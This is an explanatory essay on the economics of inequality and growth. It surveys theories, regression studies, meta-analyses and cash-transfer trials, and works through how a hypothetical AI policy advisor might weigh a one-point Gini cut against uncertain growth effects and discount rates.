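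Unequal pay can also make people work harder. In 1981 the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed workplaces as tournaments, in which workers compete for a promotion and the winner depends partly on effort and partly on luck. The reward for working harder is the pay gap between winner and loser, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning. If an extra hour a week raises that chance by 2 percentage points and the promotion is worth $10,000, the extra work adds $200 to the worker's expected pay. Raising everyone's pay equally doesn't increase this incentive. Widening the gap helps only until the added effort is a greater burden to workers than the added output is worth. The gap must also depend on effort, unlike one created by a large inheritance, which gives the heir no reason to work harder.

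Inequality could encourage invention because new products are usually expensive and rich people buy them first. When the rich have more money and everyone else has less, inventors can charge more in the early years but wait longer for a mass market. Reto Foellmi and Josef Zweimüller argued in 2006 that the higher early prices matter more, so inequality encourages research. Ferreira and colleagues describe an earlier paper by Zweimüller in which the effect of redistribution depends on whose incomes it changes. But factories that need many customers do better with a large middle class.

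### Why the effect can change sign

Galor and Moav combine the argument about saving with the one about schooling. In their model, growth comes from physical capital, such as machines, and human capital, or people's skills. A thousand machines produce as much whether one person owns them or a thousand people do. But each further year of schooling adds less to what one child can do, so a country gets more from its school spending if many children share it.

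Output is Y = A·K^α·H^(1−α), where A is the level of technology, K is physical capital, H is human capital and α is between 0 and 1. Parents pass on a fixed fraction of any income above a certain level, and nothing if they have less. Children cannot borrow, so what they receive limits how much schooling they can buy. They spend it on schooling as long as that earns a higher return than physical capital, and invest the rest in physical capital.

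When machines are scarce, the return on them is high and wages are low, so schooling isn't worth paying for. It becomes worthwhile once the ratio of physical to human capital, K/H, exceeds α / [(1 − α)γ], where γ is the skill that the first unit of spending on schooling adds.

Suppose parents pass on a fifth of any income above 50. In the early stage, a poor family with an income of 40 passes on nothing, and a rich family with an income of 250 passes on 40, all of which goes into machines. If the government moves 10 from the rich family to the poor one, the rich family passes on 2 less and the poor family, now at 50, still passes on nothing, so investment falls by 2.

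As machines accumulate, wages rise. Once the poor family earns 90, it passes on 8, which pays for some schooling but less than would be worthwhile. Moving 10 from the rich family to the poor one now leaves total investment unchanged, because the poor family passes on 2 more and the rich family 2 less. But those 2 units pay for more schooling for the poor child instead of more machines for the rich family. The schooling produces more than the machines would have, so output rises.

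The whole sequence has four stages.

| What families invest in | Position of the poor | Effect of inequality on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only | Pass on nothing | Speeds it up |
| Machines, and schooling for rich children | Pass on nothing | Could go either way |
| Machines, and schooling for all children | Buy too little schooling | Slows it down |
| Machines, and as much schooling as pays | No longer short of money for school | None |

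In the second stage, the result depends on the size of the transfer. A small transfer that leaves poor families below 50 only reduces investment. A transfer that lifts some of them above 50 also pays for schooling, which can make up for the machines that the rich no longer buy.

British history fits the order of the stages. Investment rose from 6 per cent of national output in 1760 to nearly 12 per cent in 1831 and then levelled off. The average schooling of male workers hardly changed until the 1830s, then tripled by the start of the twentieth century. These figures support the claim that skills became more important, but they don't show whether inequality helped growth before the change and hurt it afterwards.

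Galor and Moav stress that whether inequality helps or hurts growth depends on the return to human capital relative to the return to physical capital, so an advisor can't infer it from a country's income alone. A poor country that imports modern machinery may need skilled workers early, and foreign investors may supply the capital that its own rich would otherwise have to save. Equality could then help growth long before the country is rich. Full automation, however, could lower the relative return to skill again.

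The model also leaves out the losses that redistribution can cause. Galor and Moav compare economies with different distributions of income, without modeling the taxes that would turn one into the other. They also assume that everyone has the same natural ability, and accept that if people differed in ability, inequality could strengthen incentives and speed up growth even in the last stage.

### Poverty and the gap at the top

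If the richest 1 per cent of a country doubled their wealth and nobody else's changed, the girl who couldn't pay for school would be no worse off, because her schooling depends on what her own family can pay, not on how much others have. Similarly, in the third stage of Galor and Moav's model, more inequality among rich families doesn't affect output as long as all of them can still pay for schooling, but more inequality among poor families lowers it.

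The credit mechanism is therefore about poverty. It gives an advisor reason to support grants, student loans and free schools, but no reason to reduce the largest fortunes except to pay for them. *How inequality undermines institutions* (Posner, 2021) describes a view once common among policy analysts, that inequality is of no moral concern if the worst off can meet their basic needs. An output-goal advisor that believed only in the credit mechanism would favor much the same policy without holding any moral view.

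Other mechanisms depend on the gap itself. If the top 1 per cent doubled their wealth, they could put more pressure on judges, and the median voter would own a smaller share of the country's capital and want to tax it more. Resentment might grow too, though people may resent their own hardship more than other people's fortunes. But the mechanisms that favour inequality also operate among the rich, who save most and buy new products first. So the case for narrowing the gap at the top is less certain than the case for helping poor families pay for school. Some evidence supports this, including a study by Gustavo Marrero and Luis Servén that, according to Capretti and Tonni, found that inequality slows growth only through poverty.

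All these mechanisms can operate in one country at once, so it is hard to learn much from single cases. Bénabou compares South Korea with the Philippines, which had similar incomes, populations and school enrolment in the early 1960s. South Korea then grew by about 6 per cent a year for a quarter of a century, and the Philippines by about 2 per cent. South Korea was also more equal, with a Gini of 34 in 1965 compared with 51 in the Philippines. Better access to schooling could explain the difference in growth, but so could safer property or something unrelated to inequality, and Bénabou does not offer the comparison as proof.

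Even a single policy can affect growth in several ways. A tax on large fortunes that pays for secondary schools would educate children whose families can't borrow to pay for school, and might make it harder for the rich to corrupt the courts. But it would also reduce saving and weaken the incentive to build up a business. Theory gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so whether such a policy speeds up growth is an empirical question.

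## What the studies of inequality and growth have found

Since the early 1990s, economists have tried to measure the net result of all these mechanisms by relating countries' growth to their inequality. They estimate the growth effect, which is the change in yearly growth of GDP per person, in percentage points, that goes with a one-point rise in the Gini on the 0 to 100 scale. If the growth effect is −0.1, a country with a Gini of 40 grows 1 percentage point a year more slowly than a similar country with a Gini of 30. Published estimates have changed sign more than once, largely because economists changed their methods.

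### Comparing countries with one another

The first studies had little data on inequality, so they used one observation per country:

growth = a + θ × Gini + (other factors) + error.

Growth is the yearly average over 25 to 40 years, and θ is the growth effect. The Gini is usually measured at the start of that period, so that later growth cannot have caused it. The other factors include initial income, schooling and investment.

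Persson and Tabellini (1994), in *Is Inequality Harmful for Growth*, found a large negative relation between inequality and growth, but only in democracies, as their theory about votes and taxes predicts. Capretti and Tonni report that seven estimates George Clarke published in 1995 average −0.076. Bénabou wrote in a 1996 survey that such regressions all pointed towards inequality harming growth.

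These studies establish that unequal countries grew more slowly, but they are much weaker evidence that inequality was the reason. Corruption, for instance, tends to go with both high inequality and slow growth, so if a regression leaves it out, some of corruption's effect on growth will appear to be an effect of inequality. Omitting a factor can also hide harm from inequality, as it could with flexible labour markets, which may go with both more inequality and faster growth.

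Much of the pattern came from the contrast between East Asia, which was fairly equal and grew fast, and Latin America, which was unequal and grew slowly. In 1998, Klaus Deininger and Lyn Squire allowed each region its own average growth rate and could no longer distinguish the effect of income inequality from zero. Some other difference between the two regions could therefore explain the early result.

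### Following the same countries over time

In 1996 Deininger and Squire collected about 2,600 observations of inequality and kept the 682 that came from household surveys, represented the whole population and counted all kinds of income. Many countries now had several usable observations, so economists could also test whether a country grew faster or slower after its own inequality rose.

Forbes, in *A Reassessment of the Relationship Between Inequality and Growth* (2000), did this for 45 countries, using five-year periods from 1966 to 1995:

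growthᵢₜ = θ × Giniᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + (other factors) + αᵢ + ηₜ + error.

The subscript i stands for the country and t for the period. The fixed effect αᵢ is a separate constant for each country, which accounts for whatever does not change about it, such as its geography. The term ηₜ is a separate constant for each period, which accounts for shocks that hit every country at once.

A made-up example shows how the two methods can give opposite results from the same data. Country A's Gini rises from 30 to 34, and its growth rises from 4.0 to 4.4 per cent. Country B's Gini rises from 50 to 54, and its growth rises from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent. Comparing the two countries' averages gives a growth effect of −0.1 percentage points per Gini point, because B is 20 points more unequal and grows 2 points more slowly. Following each country over time gives +0.1.

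Li and Zou reported a positive relation between inequality and growth in 1998, and Forbes found one that held across many changes to the sample and the model. In Capretti and Tonni's collection, 40 estimates from Li and Zou average +0.087 and 50 from Forbes average +0.150. Forbes did not think this refuted earlier work that found a negative relation, since a country could grow faster for some years after its inequality rises even if unequal countries grow more slowly in the long run.

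Panel studies like this one are closer to what a government needs to know, which is what will happen if its own country becomes more equal. But fixed effects remove only the differences between countries that stay constant over time. Nathalie Scholl and Stephan Klasen argued in 2019 that the early positive results came largely from Eastern Europe in the 1990s, where the collapse of communism raised inequality and economies then recovered for other reasons. Forbes's sample had no countries from sub-Saharan Africa, and nearly half of it came from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. Roodman, in *A Note on the Theme of Too Many Instruments*, reran Forbes's analysis and concluded that the result probably reflected influences on both inequality and growth that the method had failed to remove.

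Measurement is a further problem, because inequality changes slowly and surveys measure it badly, so much of the recorded change over five years may be error. In *Inequality and Growth: What Can the Data Say?*, Banerjee and Duflo (2003) dropped the assumption that growth has a straight-line relation to changes in inequality, and found that growth was lower after inequality changed in either direction. Fitting a straight line to this hump-shaped relation can produce almost any slope, depending on which countries and years are in the sample. They showed that this was enough to explain why earlier estimates differed so much.

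One possible explanation for the hump is that political fights over distribution slow growth, whoever wins them. Another is that surveys may become less accurate in a crisis, when output is already collapsing, so a large recorded change in inequality would be a symptom of the crisis rather than a cause of slow growth. Banerjee and Duflo warned against interpreting their result as causal.

The studies may disagree partly because the effect of inequality changes over time. Daniel Halter and colleagues found in 2014 that inequality helps growth in the short run and hurts it later. That would make sense if the gains from saving and incentives arrive quickly, while the harm from keeping poor children out of school takes a generation to appear.

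### Redistribution and growth at the IMF

Even if inequality slows growth, the taxes that reduce it may slow growth too. Ostry, Berg and Tsangarides (2014) tried to measure the two effects separately in *Redistribution, Inequality, and Growth*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They used two Gini coefficients for each country, one for income before taxes and transfers (market inequality) and one for income afterwards (net inequality). They measured redistribution as the difference between the two, so a country with a market Gini of 50 and a net Gini of 37 redistributes 13 points.

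In their basic regression, with 828 observations, the effect of net inequality on growth is −0.14. Redistribution has a direct effect close to zero, so lowering the net Gini through taxes and transfers would raise growth on balance. Adding investment, schooling and other controls shrinks the effect of inequality to between −0.07 and −0.11.

The size of inequality's effect on growth is less certain than the regression suggests. In the paper's illustration, a rise in the net Gini from 37 to 42 lowers growth from 5 to 4.5 per cent a year, a fall of 0.5 percentage points, but the coefficient in its table implies a fall of about 0.7.

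Ostry and colleagues also studied how long periods of fast growth last. They defined a growth spell as at least five years of growth that was above 2 per cent and clearly faster than before. A one-point rise in the net Gini raised the risk that a spell would end the following year by about 6 per cent. Redistribution appeared to shorten spells only when it exceeded about 13 Gini points, and even this result disappeared in the version with the most controls. The analysis covered 62 spells, 28 of which had ended, too few to reliably detect a modest harm from redistribution.

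Ostry and colleagues' measure of redistribution leaves out free schools, health care and indirect taxes. They also assume that redistribution does not alter market inequality, although taxes may change how much people work and train. They acknowledged these limits and advised caution in inferring cause, but still concluded that governments should not assume a large trade-off between redistribution and growth.

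A journal published a revised version in 2018, with Yorbol Yakhshilikov as a fourth author. Jäntti, Pirttilä and Rönkkö (2020) criticized its data in *Redistribution, inequality, and growth revisited*. The inequality figures came from a database that imputes, or estimates, missing figures from other years or countries. Some of the results are hard to believe. Malawi supposedly redistributed 24 Gini points in 1980, more than most welfare states, and 1 point in 2005. When Jäntti and colleagues kept only country-periods with actual observations, 143 of the 828 remained, hardly any of them from Africa.

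With the real observations, inequality's estimated effect on growth in the basic regression changed little, from −0.143 to −0.125, but it was no longer distinguishable from zero. In three versions with more controls, it was −0.089, −0.002 and −0.040. In two of those three, redistribution was associated with slower growth. So the harm from inequality may be real but is not robust, and the finding that redistribution is harmless depends on data that do not exist for most poor countries. The replication is also open to Roodman's criticism of Forbes, because its basic regression used 74 instruments for 48 countries.

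An instrument is something that changes inequality and can affect growth only through that change. If rainfall, for example, changed inequality and did nothing else to the economy, economists could estimate inequality's effect on growth using only the changes in inequality that rainfall caused. Such instruments are scarce, so many studies instead use a country's own past level of inequality, which may predict later changes in its inequality very poorly.

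*Weak instruments in growth regressions* (Kraay 2015) checked four studies that used this method and had all reported that inequality strongly harms growth. According to Brueckner and Lederman, the IMF paper was one of the four. The instruments were weak in every study. When Kraay recalculated the margins of error with a method that allows for weak instruments, they included a wide range of positive and negative effects. He concluded that these studies cannot support a strong claim in either direction.

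### Poor countries, rich countries and the top of the distribution

Averages across all countries may hide opposite effects in poor and rich ones. Robert Barro found in 2000 that inequality slowed growth in poor countries and sped it up in rich ones. The effect changed sign at an income of roughly $2,000 per person in 1985 prices. Brueckner and Lederman (2018), in *Inequality and Economic Growth*, found the reverse. In their estimates, a one-point rise in the Gini raises long-run GDP per person by about 4 per cent in a country with an income of $1,000 per person, and lowers it by about 6 per cent in a country with an income of $12,000. The effect changes sign at about $3,000.

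Their finding matches Galor and Zeira's model, in which concentrated wealth can help a very poor country. It also agrees with part of Forbes's work, in which the positive effect was significant only among the poorer countries. Barro's finding fits the view that poor families in poor countries have the most trouble borrowing. Both explanations are plausible, so we can't use theory to decide which estimate to trust.

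Brueckner and Lederman construct an unusual instrument for inequality. They first estimate how a country's GDP affects its inequality, using oil prices and the incomes of trading partners. They then subtract that effect and use the remaining changes in inequality as the instrument. This deals with the possibility that growth changes inequality rather than the other way round. The method fails if something else affects both growth and inequality. Brueckner and Lederman list tax policy, social policy, trade policy and immigration as examples, and these are the changes a government would ask an advisor about.

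Their estimate of the average effect is also fragile. *How does income inequality affect economic growth?* (Brueckner and Lederman, 2015) reported that a one-point rise in the Gini lowers GDP per person by about 4.5 per cent in the long run in the average country. In the 2018 paper, a model that assumes the same effect in every country finds that GDP per person rises by about 6 per cent.

The effect of inequality on growth may also depend on where in the income distribution the inequality lies. Suppose four households have incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40, which gives a Gini of 25. The Gini rises to 27.5 if the poorest household loses 5 to the next poorest, and also if the second-richest loses 5 to the richest. A regression that contains only the Gini treats these two changes as the same. In 2005, Sarah Voitchovsky measured inequality at the top and bottom separately and found that inequality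 at the top goes with faster growth, and inequality at the bottom with slower growth.

Some research on top incomes links inequality to faster growth. *Do Rising Top Incomes Lift All Boats?* reports no systematic relation between top income shares and growth in 12 rich countries from 1905 to 2000. After 1960, however, a one-point rise in the income share of the richest tenth was associated with growth 0.12 points higher the following year. Frank (2009) found a positive long-run relation between inequality and growth in the United States, due mainly to the concentration of income at the top. But Ugo Panizza had found a negative effect among American states between 1940 and 1980, so studies of a single country disagree too.

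### What 531 estimates have in common

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies statistically. Capretti and Tonni, who wrote the most recent one on this subject, screened 3,486 records and kept 33 published articles containing 531 estimates. They required every estimate to use the Gini and to control for initial GDP per person, and they left out studies of single countries. The average effect within a study ranges from −0.195 to +0.699.

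They first calculate a weighted mean, giving an estimate with standard error σ a weight of 1/σ² so that precise estimates count for more. This mean is −0.019. They then correct for publication bias, the tendency for some results to be published more often than others. They estimate that a result with a p-value above 0.10, which could easily be due to chance, is only about 42 per cent as likely to be published as one with a p-value below 0.05. The correction changes the mean only slightly, to −0.016 (95 per cent interval −0.023 to −0.010), because journals and authors seem to favour significant results of either sign.

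An effect of −0.016 is small. A country that lowered its Gini by 10 points, which is a very large change, would grow 0.16 percentage points a year faster and have an income about 3 per cent higher after twenty years. At the mean effect, the gap in inequality between South Korea and the Philippines would explain only about 0.3 percentage points of the 4-point difference in their yearly growth.

The narrow interval describes only the mean. The estimates differ from one another far more than chance would produce, and Capretti and Tonni put the standard deviation of the underlying effects at 0.066, four times the size of the mean. If those effects follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of them lie between about −0.15 and +0.11, and around 40 per cent are positive.

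Some of the variation in the estimates comes from researchers' methods, so these results don't imply a 40 per cent chance that equality slows growth in any given country. To separate the sources of variation, Capretti and Tonni ran a regression with the estimates as the data. The table gives the main results, each with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the estimate | Shift in the growth effect |
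|---|---|
| Compares countries at one time, instead of following them | −0.067 |
| Uses net inequality | −0.060 |
| Covers only high-income countries | +0.024 |
| Allows for regional differences, when comparing countries at one time | +0.041 |
| Uses fixed effects | +0.127 |
| Uses difference GMM, which relies on changes within countries | +0.131 |

The choice of method shifts the estimates most. Adding fixed effects moves the estimate by eight times the mean effect. The shift for high-income countries is smaller but still larger than the mean effect, so inequality may not harm growth in rich countries and may even help it. Only 11 per cent of the estimates are specifically about such countries.

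Capretti and Tonni regard the result on net inequality as their main new finding. They suggest that the money families can actually spend, for example on schooling, matters more than pressure for higher taxes. The result could instead come from the studies' methods or data. All six studies that measured only net inequality used some version of GMM, the family of methods Kraay criticised, and one of them is the IMF study with the disputed data. Capretti and Tonni's statistical screening did not identify the version of GMM that Kraay examined as a separate influence, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out.

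Two earlier meta-analyses disagreed about why results vary. Laura de Dominicis and colleagues concluded in 2008 that the estimation method mattered most, especially the use of fixed effects, and found a bias towards publishing negative results. Neves, Afonso and Silva (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Reassessment of the Effects of Inequality on Growth*, found that the structure of the data mattered and the estimation method did not. They also found a bias towards publishing significant results of either sign, and a cycle in which positive and negative findings alternated in the journals.

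The 2016 analysis used 49 estimates, one for each set of results, whereas Capretti and Tonni's much larger collection shows that both data structure and method influence the estimates. All three meta-analyses found that inequality harms growth more in poor countries than in rich ones. This favours Barro over Brueckner and Lederman, though a meta-analysis is only as reliable as the studies it combines. Neves and colleagues also reported that unequal land ownership and education do more harm than unequal incomes, a comparison that the 2026 analysis excludes by design.

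Combining estimates reduces the error due to chance, but not any bias they share, and almost all of these estimates depend on controlling for every important factor or on instruments that may be weak. The data behind the average estimate are also old, centred on 1983. Blotevogel, Imamoglu and colleagues (2020) found that the estimated relations change over time and depend on which inequality data economists use, so even a correct estimate for the 1980s might be a poor guide to the 2020s.

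### How unequal the United States has become

Economists dispute the data even for the United States, which has some of the best records in the world. In *Distributional National Accounts* (2018), Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated that the richest 1 per cent received about 11 per cent of national income before tax in 1980 and about 20 per cent in 2014. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), put the recent figure closer to 14 per cent. They also found that the top share after taxes and transfers had changed little since the early 1960s.

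Both teams start from tax returns, which cover only about 60 per cent of national income. The rest includes untaxed pension income, employers' health insurance and income that people hide from the tax authorities, and each team has to decide who received it. Auten and Splinter assign less of the missing income to the top. They also adjust for falling marriage rates and for the tax reform of 1986, which led many business owners to report profits on their personal returns instead of company returns. Piketty and colleagues replied that untaxed business income is about as concentrated as taxed business income, and that Auten and Splinter spread it too widely.

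How much the dispute matters for growth depends on which estimate of inequality's effect on growth is right. If a very small group at the top receives a share S of all income, and the Gini among everyone else is G, the overall Gini is approximately S + (1 − S)G. With G at 0.40, each extra percentage point for the top group raises the overall Gini by 0.6 points, so a 6-point disagreement about the top share produces a 3.6-point disagreement about the Gini. That difference changes predicted growth by 0.06 percentage points a year at Capretti and Tonni's mean effect, and by about 0.5 percentage points at the IMF's basic estimate.

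Most growth studies take their Ginis from household surveys, which tend to under-represent the very rich, so the dispute about the top 1 per cent would not affect their results. An advisor that relied on these studies would have little evidence about large fortunes, whichever team is right.

### Two centuries of history

Piketty, Saez and Zucman also co-wrote a study of every world region from 1800 to 2025 for the World Inequality Lab, a research centre in Paris, which WID.world's *Equality and Development* (2025) summarises. In the Nordic countries in 1910, someone at the threshold of the richest 1 per cent had about 50 times the income of someone at the threshold of the poorest tenth. Today the ratio is below 5. These countries became rich over the same period. They now produce more per hour of work than the United States, although the United States spends considerably more on education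 and other human capital.

The study reports that equality and productivity have a strong positive relation over the long run, and that part of this relation remains after controlling for investment in human capital. Regions where incomes stayed very unequal, such as Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, had low and uneven productivity growth. In the United States, productivity grew more slowly after inequality began to rise around 1980.

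This is good evidence against the claim that a country has to remain unequal to become rich. It is weaker evidence that equality made the Nordic countries productive. Over the same century, those countries also expanded schooling, public services, labour rights and the vote, and the study gives these institutions the central role. If schools both raised productivity and narrowed the income gap, a tax that narrowed the gap without building any schools might not raise output. Causation could also run from wealth to equality, since rich countries can afford large welfare states. The American comparison depends on how much inequality rose after 1980, which Auten and Splinter dispute.

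### Experiments with cash

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, because chance decides who gets the money. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Dennis Egger and colleagues studied a programme in rural Kenya in which the charity GiveDirectly gave one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages received the payments and how many villages in each area did, so they could measure the effects on neighbours.

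The payments amounted to more than 15 per cent of the local economy's yearly output. Recipients consumed and owned more, and so did nearby households that had received nothing, because recipients spent much of the money at local businesses. Prices hardly rose. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar given raised local output by about $2.50.

This is the strongest causal evidence that giving money to poor people can raise output, but it doesn't test the effects of the taxes a government would need to redistribute money. The money came from foreign donors, so no one in the area paid a tax, worked less to avoid one or cut their own spending to fund it. The estimate also covers only the first couple of years, in an economy where shops and workers evidently had time to spare. In a busier economy, the same spending might mostly have raised prices.

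Other trials show what recipients do with the money. Paul Gertler and colleagues found in 2012 that Mexican families in the Oportunidades programme invested about a quarter of what they received, and that their farm income was almost 10 per cent higher after 18 months. This supports the idea that poor families have profitable investments to make but cannot borrow the money for them. In Uganda, grants of about $400 a person to young people who planned to start a trade raised earnings by 38 per cent after four years. But Christopher Blattman and colleagues found that after nine years the control group had caught up and most of the difference in income had disappeared, so the grants had mostly brought the gains forward.

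A trial in the United States found the opposite effect. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a control group $50 a month. The first group worked one to two hours a week less than the control group. Under an output goal, those hours count as a loss, whatever the recipients did with the time. The trial did not measure whether the recipients' extra spending created work for other people, which was the source of much of the gain in Kenya.

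## What an advisor should recommend when the growth effect is uncertain

The growth studies show a small average effect in favour of equality, but the estimates vary widely, and a government that asks an AI advisor for advice still wants an answer. How much the uncertainty matters depends on the advisor's goal and how far ahead it looks. The worked example below is an original calculation that uses growth figures from Capretti and Tonni.

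### One point off the Gini

Suppose a country has a Gini of 40 and is considering a policy that would lower it to 39 for good, with average income unchanged at the start. An advisor with a welfare goal treats well-being as the logarithm of income. Incomes are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of that curve, then

Gini = 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1

average log income = ln(average income) − σ²/2,

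where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A Gini of 0.40 requires a σ of 0.742, and σ²/2 is then 0.2750. A Gini of 0.39 requires a σ of 0.721, and σ²/2 is then 0.2602. The cut therefore raises average log income by 0.0148, which does as much good as raising everyone's income by about 1.5 per cent.

Economists already combine averages and inequality in similar ways. *Beyond GDP* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) builds a measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality. Western Europe is considerably closer to the United States on this measure than on GDP.

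Lowering the Gini index by one point does more good in a more unequal country. Going from 50 to 49 adds 0.0209 to average log income, while going from 30 to 29 adds 0.0102.

### Growth and the discount rate

Now suppose that inequality speeds up growth, with each Gini point adding g to the yearly growth rate. After t years, the cut has lowered everyone's log income by g × t, while the benefit of greater equality is still 0.0148. Average well-being in that year therefore differs by 0.0148 − g × t from what it would have been without the cut.

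To add up the years, the advisor needs a discount rate, d, the yearly rate at which it counts later well-being for less. The total over all future years is

0.0148/d − g/d².

This is positive as long as g is less than 0.0148 × d. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the cut is worthwhile unless a Gini point adds more than 0.074 percentage points to yearly growth. At 1 per cent the limit is 0.015 points, and at 0.1 per cent it is 0.0015. So a patient advisor will give up equality for a very small gain in growth if the gain lasts.

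Experts disagree about the right discount rate. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed over 200 of them in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), and more than three quarters would accept 2 per cent for public projects. But that rate applies to money, and part of the usual reason for discounting money is that people will be richer later. For well-being itself, the most common answer was zero, the median 0.5 per cent and the mean 1.1 per cent, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). A rate of 5 per cent is far above all of these.

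### How often the cut would be the wrong advice

The advisor doesn't know the growth effect in the country it advises. Suppose that effects across settings follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.016 and a standard deviation of 0.066, the figures from the meta-analysis. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the cut is wrong if the effect is above +0.015. That threshold is 0.031, or 0.47 standard deviations, above the mean, so the cut has a 32 per cent chance of being wrong. The other rows are calculated the same way.

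| Discount rate | Cut is wrong if the growth effect exceeds | Share of settings, welfare goal | Share of settings, output goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 9% | 40% |
| 1% | 0.015 | 32% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 0.007 | 36% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 0.0015 | 40% | 40% |

The threshold column applies only to the welfare goal. For an advisor with an output goal, the cut has no direct benefit, so it is wrong whenever inequality helps growth at all, whatever the discount rate.

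The cut is the better recommendation on average, even at a discount rate of 0.1 per cent. The total changes linearly with the growth effect, so its average over all settings equals its value at the mean effect, and the mean effect favours equality. The average benefit equals that of permanently raising everyone's income by 1.8 per cent when the discount rate is 5 per cent, by 3.1 per cent when it is 1 per cent, and by 19 per cent when it is 0.1 per cent. An advisor whose goal is output also does better on average by recommending the cut, because at the mean effect the cut raises output by 1.6 per cent after a century.

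The discount rate changes the advisor's reason for supporting equality. At 5 per cent, growth accounts for only 18 per cent of the average benefit. At 1 per cent it accounts for about half, and at 0.1 per cent for 92 per cent. So a very patient welfare-goal advisor reasons much like an output-goal advisor, and its support for equality depends on the same disputed regressions.

### How far to trust these numbers

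The most questionable assumption is that the change in growth lasts forever. The estimates in Capretti and Tonni's collection measure growth over periods of 1 to 40 years, averaging about 10, so they can't show what happens over centuries. If the change in growth stops after 20 years and leaves incomes permanently higher or lower, the cut is wrong in only 2 per cent of settings when the discount rate is 5 per cent, 7 per cent when it is 1 per cent and 8 per cent when it is 0.1 per cent. Patience then matters much less, because inequality would have to add 1.5 per cent to incomes within 20 years to make up for the loss of equality.

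Part of the spread comes from differences in researchers' methods. If these account for half of the variance, the standard deviation of the real effects is 0.047, and the shares for a welfare goal fall to 3 per cent at a discount rate of 5 per cent and 25 per cent at 1 per cent. But disagreement about methods also makes the mean uncertain, and an error in the mean would affect the advice in every country at once. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the advisor would, on average, recommend against the cut if the true mean were 0.031 higher than the estimate, which is about a quarter of the shift that fixed effects produce.

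The estimates may also not be causal. If something like corruption both raises inequality and slows growth, a tax that narrows income gaps without reducing corruption may do nothing for growth. A welfare-goal advisor would still recommend reducing inequality for its direct benefit, but an output-goal advisor would have no reason to.

The example also leaves out any income lost through the policy itself. If the policy costs 1 per cent of national income, the direct benefit shrinks from 0.0148 to 0.0048, and the share of settings in which the cut is wrong at a discount rate of 5 per cent rises from 9 to 27 per cent. For an advisor whose goal is output, it would take about 62 years at the mean growth effect just for yearly output to return to what it would have been without the policy.

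### Cowen's case for putting growth first

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) that a society should decide how much to redistribute based on the long run. Comment's *The Elusive Common Good* describes his rule as redistributing up to the point that maximises sustainable growth, which could mean more or less redistribution than now. In his view, absolute human rights limit what a government may do to pursue growth.

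Much of the argument depends on compounding. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Cowen points out that an extra 2 percentage points of growth a year triples income after 55.5 years. He also holds that future people's well-being should not count for less just because it is distant in time. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (Wiblin 2018), he says that a discount rate of 5 or 7 per cent can make a nickel today worth more than the survival of the world centuries from now. He thinks growth gives people more of almost everything they value, and so leaves nearly everyone better off over a few generations.

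On this view, someone who cares about the poor should think of all the poor people who will ever live. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2018), a blog post by a colleague of Cowen's, quotes Cowen's conclusion that growth and a stable civilisation will help the poor most in the longer run. DBx adds that redistribution takes effort away from production.

The example supports part of this. If inequality does help growth in some country, with an effect of +0.066, the benefit of the one-point cut is gone after 22 years, and the cut leaves every later generation worse off. An advisor that looked only one decade ahead would miss this loss.

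But Cowen's rule is an objection only to redistribution that slows growth, as he says himself. He supports programmes against malnutrition and expects wise spending on education to raise growth. If the mean estimate is right, the cut is the better choice for the average country under his rule. The stakes are also much smaller than in his examples. With an effect of +0.066, the cut leaves incomes 3.6 per cent lower after 55.5 years, whereas his 2 percentage points of extra annual growth would triple them.

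The argument also holds only if gains in income last. Wiblin mentions statistical evidence that shocks to GDP are sometimes permanent, and Cowen cites work linking regions' prosperity today to their prosperity many centuries ago. This evidence suggests that a country can stay ahead for a very long time, but it doesn't show that one policy can make a country grow faster forever. Cowen says his weakest point is the fear that progress reverts to the mean, which would make improvements temporary. He replies that even if the probability of decline is 37 per cent, the possibility of progress still dominates the expected value.

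That answer works against a general collapse, but it is less convincing if countries catch up with one another. If 5 per cent of any income gap that a policy opens disappears each year, the limit on g in the example becomes 0.0148 × (d + 0.05). An advisor with a discount rate near zero would then treat the cut almost exactly as an advisor with a 5 per cent rate does in the table, and the cut would be wrong in about 8 per cent of settings.

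In the Cato Unbound debate, Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College asks why people today should give up equality for descendants who will be much richer anyway. Logarithmic well-being leaves this point out, since a 1 per cent rise in income does the same good at any income. If marginal utility falls faster, with an elasticity of 1.25 instead of 1, and incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, a discount rate of 0.1 per cent has the same effect as one of 0.6 per cent. The direct benefit of equality also rises by a quarter. Together these changes lower the share of settings in which the cut is wrong from 40 to 34 per cent, so Kim's point matters, but its effect is modest.

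Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it* objects that well-being may rise by only 1 or 2 per cent each time income per person doubles. It accepts that this also weakens the case for redistribution. In the example, so small a rise shrinks the benefits of equality and growth by the same factor, so the advisor's recommendation stays the same.

An advisor following Cowen's rule would also need to know what to maximise. Cowen's target is "Wealth Plus", which counts leisure, household work and the environment as well as GDP. *Comment* says that the concept keeps changing as he adds to it, and the Cato Institute's review of his book *Stubborn Attachments* says that he leaves sustainability largely undefined. Whoever completes the definition will therefore determine many of the advisor's recommendations.

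### Beckstead and the ripple effects of saving a life

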